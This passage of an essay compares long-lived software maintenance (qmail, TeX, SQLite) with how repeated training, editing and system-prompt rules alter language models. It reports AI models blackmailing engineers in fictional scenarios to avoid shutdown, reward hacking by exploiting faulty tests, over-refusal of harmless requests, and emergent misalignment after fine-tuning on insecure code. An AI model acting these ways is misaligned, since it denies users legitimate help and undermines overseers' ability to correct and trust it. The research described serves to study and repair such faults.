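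Bernstein saved code in qmail by letting the operating system do work that Sendmail does itself. Before following a user's delivery instructions, Sendmail checks whether that user may read the file containing them, and keeps track of who is responsible for the instructions. qmail starts a separate delivery program under the user's own account, so the operating system enforces the permissions. This takes some extra computer time, which Bernstein considered a minor drawback.

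One of Bernstein's early bugs resembles the GETCOMM example. A function that dated outgoing messages kept the date in a shared variable and didn't update it if it was already filled in. That was fine in a program that sent one message and stopped. Bernstein had written the function himself but forgotten how it worked, and when he reused it in a program that sent many messages, a message could go out with the previous one's date.

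Bernstein wrote that he did not reduce the amount of trusted code in qmail. He calls code untrusted if nothing it does can harm the user. An example is a picture decoder that can only read one picture file and write out one image. An attacker who takes over the decoder can only change that image, which they could have done by sending a different picture. None of qmail ran under such limits, so a bug anywhere in it could have been a security hole. Bernstein credited qmail's security record to its having very few bugs.

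In March 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. He raised the reward to $1,000 in 2007 and wrote that nobody had found one. The offer excluded attacks that only overload the service and faults in other software.

### How an old flaw became dangerous

The security researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail in 2005. Bernstein wrote in his review that the closest qmail had come to a security hole was a problem Guninski pointed out, a 32-bit counter that the code did not check for overflow. Bernstein considered it harmless because available memory limited the counter's growth, and the standard configuration limited that memory. If such a counter counts bytes, it cannot overflow until the program holds at least two gigabytes of data, which was a lot for a mail server in 2005.

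Memory later became cheap. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2005-1513* (2020), one of the flaws Guninski found affects 64-bit computers with a large amount of virtual memory, and an attacker can trigger it with a very large request. In May 2020 the security company Qualys showed that an attacker could use this flaw to run their own code on a mail server. Qualys' *15 years later* (2020) explains that nobody had fixed the three flaws because people believed that attackers could not exploit them in a default installation.

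Bernstein replied that he runs every qmail service with a low memory limit and recommends that others do the same. This blocks attacks on all three flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020). Servers without a limit were still vulnerable. Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts rather than qmail, so Qualys received no reward. That fits the terms of his offer, but he decided what counted as a hole, so his record of no security holes is weaker evidence than it sounds.

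This is the kind of design aging that Parnas attributed to "lack of movement". The code stayed the same, but computers changed until one of the code's assumptions became false. The Patriot's rounding error became dangerous in a similar way.

Bernstein stopped developing qmail in 1998, so users who wanted new features had to add them themselves. They maintained several versions of their own, including netqmail, and many separate patches. Bonaccorso (2020) noted in *netqmail security update* that Debian, a Linux distribution, shipped netqmail with additional patches. In 2020 Qualys also found two flaws in qmail-verify, an add-on in Debian's package. Bernstein kept his own code small by refusing features, but other people had to choose, combine and check the additions.

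### Knuth's log of errors

The computer scientist Donald Knuth began designing TeX in 1977 and hoped to finish it during a sabbatical year. The project took about nine years, and he gave up a good deal of teaching for it. He recorded every change he made after the program first ran and published the list, which by then had more than 850 entries, in *The Errors of TEX* (Knuth, 1989). He counted new features as errors too, because they were necessary only where the original design fell short.

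Donald Knuth threw away his first version of TeX, which had about 4,600 statements, and began writing a new one in 1981 using what he had learned. The new program, written in a different programming language, grew to about 14,000 statements, so TeX did not stay small while he was developing it.

Knuth left the first attempt at TeX to two students while he travelled. When he took over, he found a gap in his own specification about every 15 minutes. He concluded that the designer of a new kind of system must also program it, be its first heavy user and write its manual. This is close to Naur's view that the important knowledge is in the programmers' heads.

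Users constantly asked for extensions to TeX, and Knuth turned down whatever did not fit. He described himself as "an extremely conservative filter" who believed almost every day that it was finished. But he sometimes changed his mind. He resisted a request to let users do calculations inside TeX, then slowly came to see the need, and the feature became a basic part of the second version.

He also wrote TRIP, a deliberately absurd and convoluted test document meant to break the program. It runs almost all of TeX's code. Knuth estimated that he had spent at least 200 hours maintaining it. TRIP has caught subtle faults in hundreds of versions of TeX that other people adapted for their computers. Its weakness was that Knuth had to check by hand that the expected output was correct, and he twice discovered that TeX had never handled part of TRIP correctly.

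Knuth has continued the log, also under the title *The Errors of TEX*:

| Period | New entries | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1982 | 519 | First version |
| 1982 to April 1987 | 330 | Second version, after its initial debugging |
| August 1987 to August 1989 | 28 | Mostly small faults |
| September 1989 | 11 | Extensions, mainly for languages other than English |
| October 1989 to September 1994 | 44 | Corrections and a few additions |
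| 1995 to 2002 | 6 | Corrections |
| 2008 | 8 | Tune-up |
| 2014 | 1 | Tune-up (entry 947) |
| 2021 | 10 | Tune-up |

Knuth broke what he called his "firm commitment" to keeping TeX stable when he extended it in 1989. In the log, he marked entries that arose from earlier ones. Of the 44 entries that followed the extensions, 18 trace back to them, either directly or through an earlier follow-up. One change, to how TeX joins letters into combined characters, led directly to eight later entries, two of which needed further corrections. The new features were added in a month, but the repairs continued for five years, even though TeX was carefully maintained by its original author.

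The small number of recent entries does not mean that few faults were left. Before the 2021 tune-up, Fuchs's *Beyond Trip and Trap* described new tests of Knuth's original code that found tricky bugs TRIP had missed. The rise from one entry to ten probably reflects harder searching more than any decline in the code.

### Stability at the price of known faults

Knuth stopped adding features to TeX soon after version 3.0, which included the 1989 extensions. Each correction now adds a digit to the version number, which approaches π. According to The TeX FAQ's *What is the future of TeX?*, he wants the number to become exactly π when he dies, and he wants nobody to change his code after that. Volunteers screen bug reports, and Knuth reviews them in batches. His 2014 tune-up came six years after the one in 2008, and the next was in 2021.

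Knuth leaves some faults in TeX on purpose. In *The TeX Tuneup of 2008*, he gives the example of an inch, which is 4,736,286.72 of TeX's smallest units. TeX drops the fraction instead of rounding up. Rounding up would be a simple repair, but it would move line and page breaks in an enormous number of existing documents, so he called it unthinkable. The developers of MetaPost, a related drawing program, had recently made a similar repair, correcting the measured size of its pictures, usually by a tiny amount. This affected nearly 200 illustrations in his books, and he spent three days fixing the pages.

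TeX is therefore reliable mainly in that it keeps doing the same thing. Knuth also said he never meant it to withstand malicious attacks, only reasonable use.

Other people do the work that Knuth declines to do. Most users now run pdfTeX, and two other successors, XeTeX and LuaTeX, handle Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems. Developers who adapt Knuth's program put their changes in separate "change files" and leave his master copy untouched.

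### SQLite and its tests

SQLite is a database engine that runs inside other programs, such as web browsers and phone apps. By the project's own count in 2023, it had about 156,000 lines of code and about 92 million lines of tests, or roughly 590 lines of tests per line of code. Anyone may use the code, but the small team behind it does not normally accept contributions from outsiders.

The team requires its tests to exercise every branch of the core code in both directions. The tests must also meet a stricter standard from aviation, called modified condition/decision coverage, under which they have to show that each condition in a compound test can change the outcome by itself. The shop's Acme patch, which has two conditions, would need three tests:

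| Customer | Country | Free delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Acme | Home | Yes |
| Someone else | Home | No |
| Acme | Abroad | No |

The first two rows would satisfy the rule about branches. But if a programmer accidentally deleted the condition on the country, only the last row would fail. A team with tests like these can change code that nobody fully remembers and quickly find out if the change broke something.

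### Whether these programs refute Lehman's law

The law of increasing complexity concerns programs that people keep changing, so TeX and qmail, whose authors mostly stopped changing them, are weak evidence against it. They fit the law of continuing change quite well, since most TeX users moved to a successor and qmail's users wrote patches. Knuth also made TeX more like an S-type program by freezing it, because its existing behaviour became the specification and it no longer has to change as the world around it changes.

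SQLite is a better test of the law because its developers have kept adding to it. It appears to fit the law's exception for programs whose owners work to limit complexity. However, software tests mainly check what a program does, and a badly organised program can pass them all. Counts of code and tests also don't show whether a typical change takes longer than it used to.

All three programs have a fairly narrow purpose and a person or small team able to refuse features. Not all of them were tested exhaustively. Bernstein admitted that his tests of qmail had missed cases involving unusual characters in account names and files that were temporarily unavailable. Their operating environments were not equally stable either. Knuth protected TeX from differences between computers by avoiding fractional arithmetic that could round differently on each, whereas qmail relied on a memory limit that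 some installations did not set.

People study these programs because they succeeded, so their shared features are not a reliable recipe for success. Many programs with one strict author and few features have probably disappeared without anyone writing about them. Nourry and colleagues found that open-source projects that lose their core developers usually fail to attract new ones. A fair test would start with programs whose authors refused features early on and follow all of them, including the failures. Knuth and Bernstein were also exceptionally able programmers with university jobs, so they could turn down requests that a company might have had to accept.

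### Old flaws that AI systems found

AI systems have begun to find flaws in carefully maintained code. In July 2025 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory-corruption flaw in released versions of SQLite. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code for security problems. The flaw could have let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

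Careless work would probably have left many more flaws, but the ones found show the limits of coverage rules. A test can run every branch of a program without trying the values that make it fail. qmail's unchecked counter, for example, would give the right answer in every test that used less than a couple of gigabytes of memory.

Software also stays reliable only if someone is willing to fix old flaws when they are found. The TeX Users Group lists a bug that lets an unusual document crash TeX. Developers have fixed it in pdfTeX and XeTeX, but the fix to Knuth's original has to wait for the next tune-up.

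## What repeated training and editing do to a network

Knuth can repair the bug that crashes TeX by changing the lines responsible and leaving the rest of the program as it is. A developer cannot do that with a neural network, such as a language model, because no part of it has a separate function. Each weight helps to calculate many different answers, so a training step that corrects one answer shifts others too. Researchers call this interference. It results from entanglement, the property that changing one behaviour of a learned system alters others.

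### Three questions and two weights

A very small invented network shows how this happens. Whether it refuses a question depends on two features, a mention of medicines and a mention of mixing. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

score = w₁ × medicines + w₂ × mixing

The network refuses any question that scores above 0.5. The weights start at 0.1 and 0.2, so "Can I mix these two medicines?" scores 0.3 and gets an answer. That answer is dangerous, so the developer trains the network to give the question a score of 1. The standard training method changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. Both features are equally strong in this question, so the weights share the increase of 0.7 equally and become 0.45 and 0.55.

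The medicine question now scores 1, but "How do I mix paint?" has risen from 0.2 to 0.55, so the network refuses it. If the developer then trains the paint question down to 0, only the second weight changes, dropping to 0. The medicine question's score falls to 0.45, and the network gives the dangerous answer again.

| Stage | Weights | Mixing medicines | Mixing paint | Dose of one medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
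| Start | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, answers | 0.20, answers | 0.10, answers |
| After correcting the medicine question | 0.45, 0.55 | 1.00, refuses | 0.55, refuses | 0.45, answers |
| After correcting the paint question | 0.45, 0 | 0.45, answers | 0, answers | 0.45, answers |
| Trained on all three questions together | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, refuses | 0.33, answers | 0.33, answers |

The last row shows that two weights can handle all three questions. Training on the three examples together, with targets of 1, 0 and 0, finds those weights, so the damage came from making the corrections one after another.

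It also depended on how much the questions had in common. In a model with billions of weights, most pairs of questions probably overlap much less than these do, so the example cannot show how much interference matters in practice. Researchers have measured four effects of continued training and editing, and interference contributes to at least three.

### Networks that stop learning

The exception may be loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Losing old abilities is a separate problem, called catastrophic forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. The tasks stayed equally hard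 on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. An earlier version of the work, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. At 77%, the networks did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and can only add up weighted pixels.

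In another test, the researchers taught a network 100 kinds of picture, five at a time, and kept training it on the old kinds as well. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Many of the small calculating units in these networks had almost stopped producing a signal, and others had become near copies of each other. Dohare and colleagues therefore changed the training method so that it kept resetting a few of the least-used units. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the 100-picture test, the method reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 training steps, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A penalty on large weights also worked well on the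 two-picture tasks.

These networks were tiny by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, measured how quickly the copy's errors fell, and discarded it.

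All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, the smallest ones first. For a model with P weights, the decline began after about

0.000013 × P^0.83

blocks of five billion tokens. By this formula a model with ten times as many weights can train about 6.7 times as long before it starts to decline. For a model with seven billion weights, the predicted onset is about nine trillion tokens. Some released models have trained for longer than that, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, at 15 trillion.

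However, the prediction extrapolates from a curve fitted to much smaller models, and it gives only the start of the decline. The measured effect was small, and differences between the eight languages often hid it. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

The cause of the decline is unsettled. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that neither the number of dormant units nor the size of the weights consistently tracked it. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that just before a network fails to learn a new task, the error surface has gone flat in most directions, leaving the training method little to follow.

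Loss of plasticity resembles Lehman's law more closely than the other effects do, since it makes later changes harder. But correcting one fault in a language model takes very little training compared with the trillions of tokens used to pretrain it, and Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. It mainly matters to developers who want to keep training the same weights for years.

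### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which makes up much of post-training, is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, even when it improves the model beforehand. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers had published copies from different stages of pretraining. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on three trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall results were no better than those of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

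Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to growing sensitivity. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that both the noise and fine-tuning did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. For example, if extra pretraining adds two points to a model's score but makes fine-tuning remove three more points than it otherwise would, the finished model scores one point lower.

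Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this sensitivity to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. They argue that this lets the model settle where the error surface is sharply curved, so a small movement in any of the steep directions raises the error a lot. They also fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each, at several learning rates. All four lost some of their general ability. Among versions that had learned the new examples equally well, those trained in smaller steps had lost less.

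The damage therefore depends partly on how a developer makes the change. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less harm from overtraining when the switch from pretraining text to instruction examples is gradual, or when some pretraining text stays in the mixture throughout. Keeping old examples in the mixture is also the remedy in the last row of the two-weight table.

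Springer and colleagues followed a model with seven billion weights up to three trillion tokens of training and did not see overtraining. This fits the delay that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict for larger models, but it also means the evidence for overtraining comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Writing facts into the weights

Model editing is the nearest thing to patching a network. An editor changes one fact in a finished model, such as the name of a country's president, by adjusting a small share of the weights. The main methods treat part of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "The president of the United States is", it turns the subject into a list of numbers called a key. It multiplies the key by a block of weights to get a second list, the value, which leads to the answer. The editor works out which value would produce the new answer,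 then changes the block so that the key yields that value. The change is chosen to disturb the values of a sample of other keys as little as possible. If two keys overlap, changing the value for one also changes the value for the other, just as the medicine question affected the paint question.

Early editing methods worked well for changing one fact but badly for changing many. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a method called ROME to make up to 1,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Facts related to the edited ones also drifted. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model forget nearly all the earlier ones and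 left it unable to do any of the test tasks. These "disabling" edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

Part of the problem was the editing method itself. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) presents a corrected version that avoids the sudden collapses. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the gradual decline to growth in the edited weights, which gave the edited layers far too much influence on the output. By limiting this growth, they made 10,000 edits without loss of performance on other tasks.

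Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared making edits one at a time with batch editing, which computes one change to fit all the new facts at once. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, two well-known methods failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while the batch version still worked after 10,000.

They then derived a way of making edits one at a time that gives exactly the batch result at every step, at least when each layer has its own independent target. It keeps a running summary of all the earlier keys, and works out each change relative to the original weights rather than the edited ones. In theory, the weights could grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number if it partly protects them. Under the new method their growth has a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues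 tested it on Qwen3-8B, another model with eight billion weights, using a set of deliberately false facts:

| Edits so far | Gives the new fact | Gives it when the question is reworded | Keeps answers to unrelated questions | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The scores in the first and last columns are impressive, but the others are much less so. About half the edits failed when the prompt was reworded, so the model had partly learned a phrase rather than a fact. The score for unrelated questions was already very low at 1,000 edits, where the table begins, and the table does not show the unedited model's score. On a second set, made of true facts, edits worked on reworded prompts at least 84% of the time, and the score for unrelated questions stayed at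 37% to 38%.

All of these experiments used models with at most eight billion weights, and the facts came from test sets. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) reports that simple continued fine-tuning did better than the specialised editing methods on a large collection of real factual updates. Retrieval, which looks facts up in a separate store and adds them to the prompt, did far better than either. It takes more computing each time someone uses the model, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so updates don't interfere with what the model has already learned. Retrieval therefore seems a better default than editing for facts that change.

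### Narrow training that spreads

Interference can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge of facts, and researchers have shown this in publicly released models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, in 20% of the responses sampled on eight unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

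Three comparison models did not show the same effect. One was trained on secure code, another on examples of obeying harmful requests, and the third on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

The test had only eight questions, which the researchers had chosen for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested became reliably misaligned in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Insecure code may be a fairly weak trigger, however, since Betley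 and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice misaligned much smaller models.

The two groups disagree about whether stopping early helps. Betley and colleagues tracked a model with 32 billion weights during training and saw no clear point at which it had learned the task but not the misbehaviour. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the misbehaviour came later than the coding skill. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided a detectable effect and kept at least 90% of the skill. They counted a model as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so they could have missed slight misalignment. Still, the same pattern appeared in several model families, which is good evidence that much of the harm comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

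Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Several groups have found patterns of activity inside models that seem to correspond to a malicious character, and they think training on insecure code strengthens this character everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue for a mechanism closer to the two-weight example. Before the harmful training, they fed 822 ordinary prompts to models and measured how close the model's internal representation of each prompt was to its representation of the training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training (average correlation between distance and harm −0.73). When they put the same training content in another format, such as medical advice written as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half.

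This explanation makes the spread predictable, which would help developers. However, an AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.6). The explanation also doesn't entirely rule out the other account. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question is still open, and different training sets produce different kinds of misbehaviour.

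The training is fairly easy to undo, but the results are fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to correct the model within 40 examples and protect it from the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths.

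Other remedies may only hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises a study of three such remedies. All three lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but certain prompts, some of them harmless, could still trigger the behaviour. A developer who tested the model without those prompts would think the patch had worked.

It is much less clear how far this applies to ordinary corrections. Emergent misalignment comes from training on bad answers, while a developer correcting a fault trains on good ones, and training on the secure code did not make GPT-4o misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein note from earlier work that harmless training can still weaken a model's safeguards a little. Accidental misalignment is more worrying. A model in training can learn to cheat on its tasks, for example by exploiting a faulty test, and get a good grade for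 it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose as models learned to do this, but not in models that never learned it.

### Corrections that coexist

The same research also includes cases where a model takes a great many edits without obvious harm, such as when the edits are made in a batch or when each edit is rescaled to suit the model's current state. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results over as many as two million rescaled edits, although its developers did not have the budget to run their broader checks on the model at that scale. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that, with rescaling, early edits make later ones steadier. Parnas described the opposite in programs, where each careless change makes the next one harder.

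Bad training examples also do little damage when mixed with enough good ones. In an experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, the model became broadly misaligned only when at least 75% of its training examples contained insecure code. Later training on a small number of harmless examples reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different field.

In most of these cases, the training or editing method takes the old behaviour into account while adding the new. That is easy in an experiment, where the researchers have every earlier example or edit. But the developer of a released model has to decide which of thousands of past corrections to keep in the training mixture, and whether they are still consistent with one another.

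## Corrections that pile up in training data and instructions

A developer may have thousands of past corrections to manage, but companies rarely publish the full history of even one. OpenAI did so for a harmless fault in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### From a complaint to a correction

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

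A second investigation found that most of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI had trained the personality with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy grader tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI used this grader only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. The example answers used to train GPT-5.5 also contained many creature words, probably because earlier models had written some of those answers.

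OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. The habit also extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

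That correction mostly took things away, but when a model lacks a behaviour, developers usually have to add examples. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations and settled on a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all the training examples had been ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model worked as an agent with tools. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept answers in which the model behaved well, and tested whether training on them helped. Anthropic used this kind of data in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The original fault therefore led to a new set of examples and a new evaluation.

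### Three generations of one training mixture

Most developers keep such data private. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that no developer had released the post-training data for any of the 50 top-ranked models on ChatBotArena, a site where users compare models. The best public record comes from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the training data for its Tülu and Olmo models.

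Post-training for these models now has three main stages: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers; preference training, where it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer; and then reinforcement learning. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists the datasets Ai2 used in the first stage for Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) gives the exact total for Tülu 3, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown for Olmo 3.

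| Examples in the first stage | Tülu 2 (2023) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | about 320,000 | 939,344 | 2.1 million |
| Users' conversations with chatbots | 114,000 | 100,000 | 302,406 |
| Mathematics | no separate set | about 332,000 | at least 219,937 |
| Following precise instructions | no separate set | 29,000 | 136,833 |
| Logic puzzles | no separate set | no separate set | 159,882 |
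| Safety | no separate set | about 110,000 | includes a set of 10,957 from Tülu 3 |

The total grew more than sixfold in two years, but most of the additions teach abilities rather than repair faults. Ai2 also left at least six of Tülu 2's 16 datasets out of Tülu 3 (ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca, Code Alpaca, LIMA, WizardLM and Open-Orca), which together made up about two-thirds of the old mixture. A set of about 7,000 OpenAssistant conversations has remained in all three generations. A tiny set of "hardcoded" answers lasted at least until Tülu 3, where it grew from 140 examples to 240.

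A training mixture is easier to prune than an old program, because deleting one dataset doesn't require anyone to edit the others. But it is hard to know what each dataset contributes, since its effects mix with all the others in the weights. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning runs took too long and cost too much for the team to do this for every dataset. They ran short trials on one dataset at a time, picked the most promising, and occasionally tested the whole mixture. They then reused the smaller model's mixture for the larger one because they lacked time and computing power.

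One full training run of the smaller model took about 15 days, and later six days with better software. With ten datasets in a mixture, leaving out each one in turn takes ten runs, or 60 days at the faster speed if they run one after another. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs.

According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), Nvidia released more than 40 million post-training examples for its Llama-Nemotron models, over 40 times as many as in Tülu 3's first stage. Lambert and colleagues describe a general move from a simple two-step recipe to multiple rounds of training, and cite Meta's Llama papers among their examples. Neither the figure nor the description shows how many training examples repair particular faults.

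A model can also improve without more data. VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training* reports that Ai2 improved the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model by training it for another 21 days on the same reinforcement-learning dataset. The model's score rose by more than five points on AIME, a mathematics competition.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety examples can cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as the two-weight network did with the question about mixing paint. A real model might refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process (stop a running program) if most of its training examples about killing ended in a refusal.

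Developers usually correct excessive refusals by adding examples of harmless requests that look suspicious but get a helpful answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) warns that without such a balance, its safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, which could teach a model to refuse short requests in general. The team therefore had the model write three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one.

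When Lambert and colleagues left the safety datasets, about 12% of the mixture, out of Tülu 3's first training stage, most other skills stayed about the same. This is good evidence that safety corrections do not interfere much with mathematics or coding. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because few mathematics questions look dangerous. Lambert and colleagues also found that contrasting prompts helped stop the model from refusing safe requests. They kept back a separate set of tests for every skill except safety, so their safety scores come from tests they had consulted while developing the model.

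Later training can partly undo a safety correction. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests. The model has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which reasons at length first.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
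|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Preference training raised the rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The largest Tülu 3 model had a similar dip in its average safety score, which fell from 87.7 after supervised fine-tuning to 85.5 after preference training and ended at 86.7, while its average on the other tests rose from 76.3 to 80.0. These changes are modest compared with the original improvement, but they suggest that developers need to recheck a safety correction after every later stage, and perhaps repeat it.

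A low rate of unsafe answers is also ambiguous, since a model that refused every request would score zero. The rise after preference training could partly reflect a drop in over-refusal, which a test of only harmful requests cannot detect.

Filters outside the model have the same problem. According to a notice in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), safeguards on the company's stronger Fable models redirect some queries to Opus 5. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively, accepts that they will "sometimes catch harmless requests", and says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even that rate can produce many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of every million sessions are dangerous and the filter triggers in 4% of sessions. Then at least 39,000 of the 40,000 sessions it interrupts, or 97.5%, are harmless.

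### Special cases in the system prompt

System prompts are quick to edit, so they tend to collect special cases. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude app, and the November 2026 version for Opus 5 runs to roughly 27,000 characters. One instruction recommends a particular eating-disorder helpline because another has closed. Another section covers doses of children's medicines. It applies only if the user says the medicine is for a child and isn't asking as a health professional for work, and it treats several cases separately, such as when a doctor has prescribed the medicine or the model can't find the product's label. The section contains at least seven conditions, so it would score at least 8 by McCabe's method if written as code.

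Some instructions offset others. Near the top of the prompt, Anthropic tells the model to help by default and not to decline requests merely because they are edgy or hypothetical. This instruction balances the prompt as contrasting examples balance training data. A little further down, Anthropic tells the model that shorter replies are safer if a conversation feels "risky or off".

Outside observers have traced the origins of a few instructions. In September 2026, within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, Anthropic added a long section to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 that forbids reproducing song lyrics. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubted that this was a coincidence. The same section bans drawings of copyrighted characters. In its example, a parent asks for a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner,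 and Claude declines and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Claude offered him the axolotl in almost the same words. The model had followed the rule but also copied details that were meant only as illustration.

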